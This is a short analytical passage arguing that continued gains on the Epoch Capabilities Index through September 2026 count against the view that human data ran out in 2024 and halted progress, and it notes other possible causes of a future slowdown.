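Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not plateaued by September 2026. This is strong evidence against the combined view that developers exhausted the useful human data in 2024 and that exhaustion stops progress soon afterwards. The index does not show whether the first claim, the second or both are wrong. Epoch AI's median forecast for exhaustion is 2028, and if that is right, the main test of whether exhaustion stops progress has not yet taken place.

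The record also cannot show how long the newer sources of improvement will last. Reinforcement learning could run short of tasks with reliable checks, or become too expensive to expand, just as pretraining may run short of text. The index has risen steadily since 2024, but a straight line fitted to two years of data is consistent both with these methods bringing improvements for a long time and with a single large gain that is nearly complete.

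A slowdown in 2027 would not prove the exhaustion argument right either. Carlini compares AI with the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold in seven years, then halved within five and never recovered. People stopped going to the Moon, although it was still physically possible. AI companies could also slow down deliberately, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in September 2026. To attribute a slowdown to a shortage of data, researchers would need to find companies that kept increasing their spending on computation, research and new tasks but got less improvement than before.
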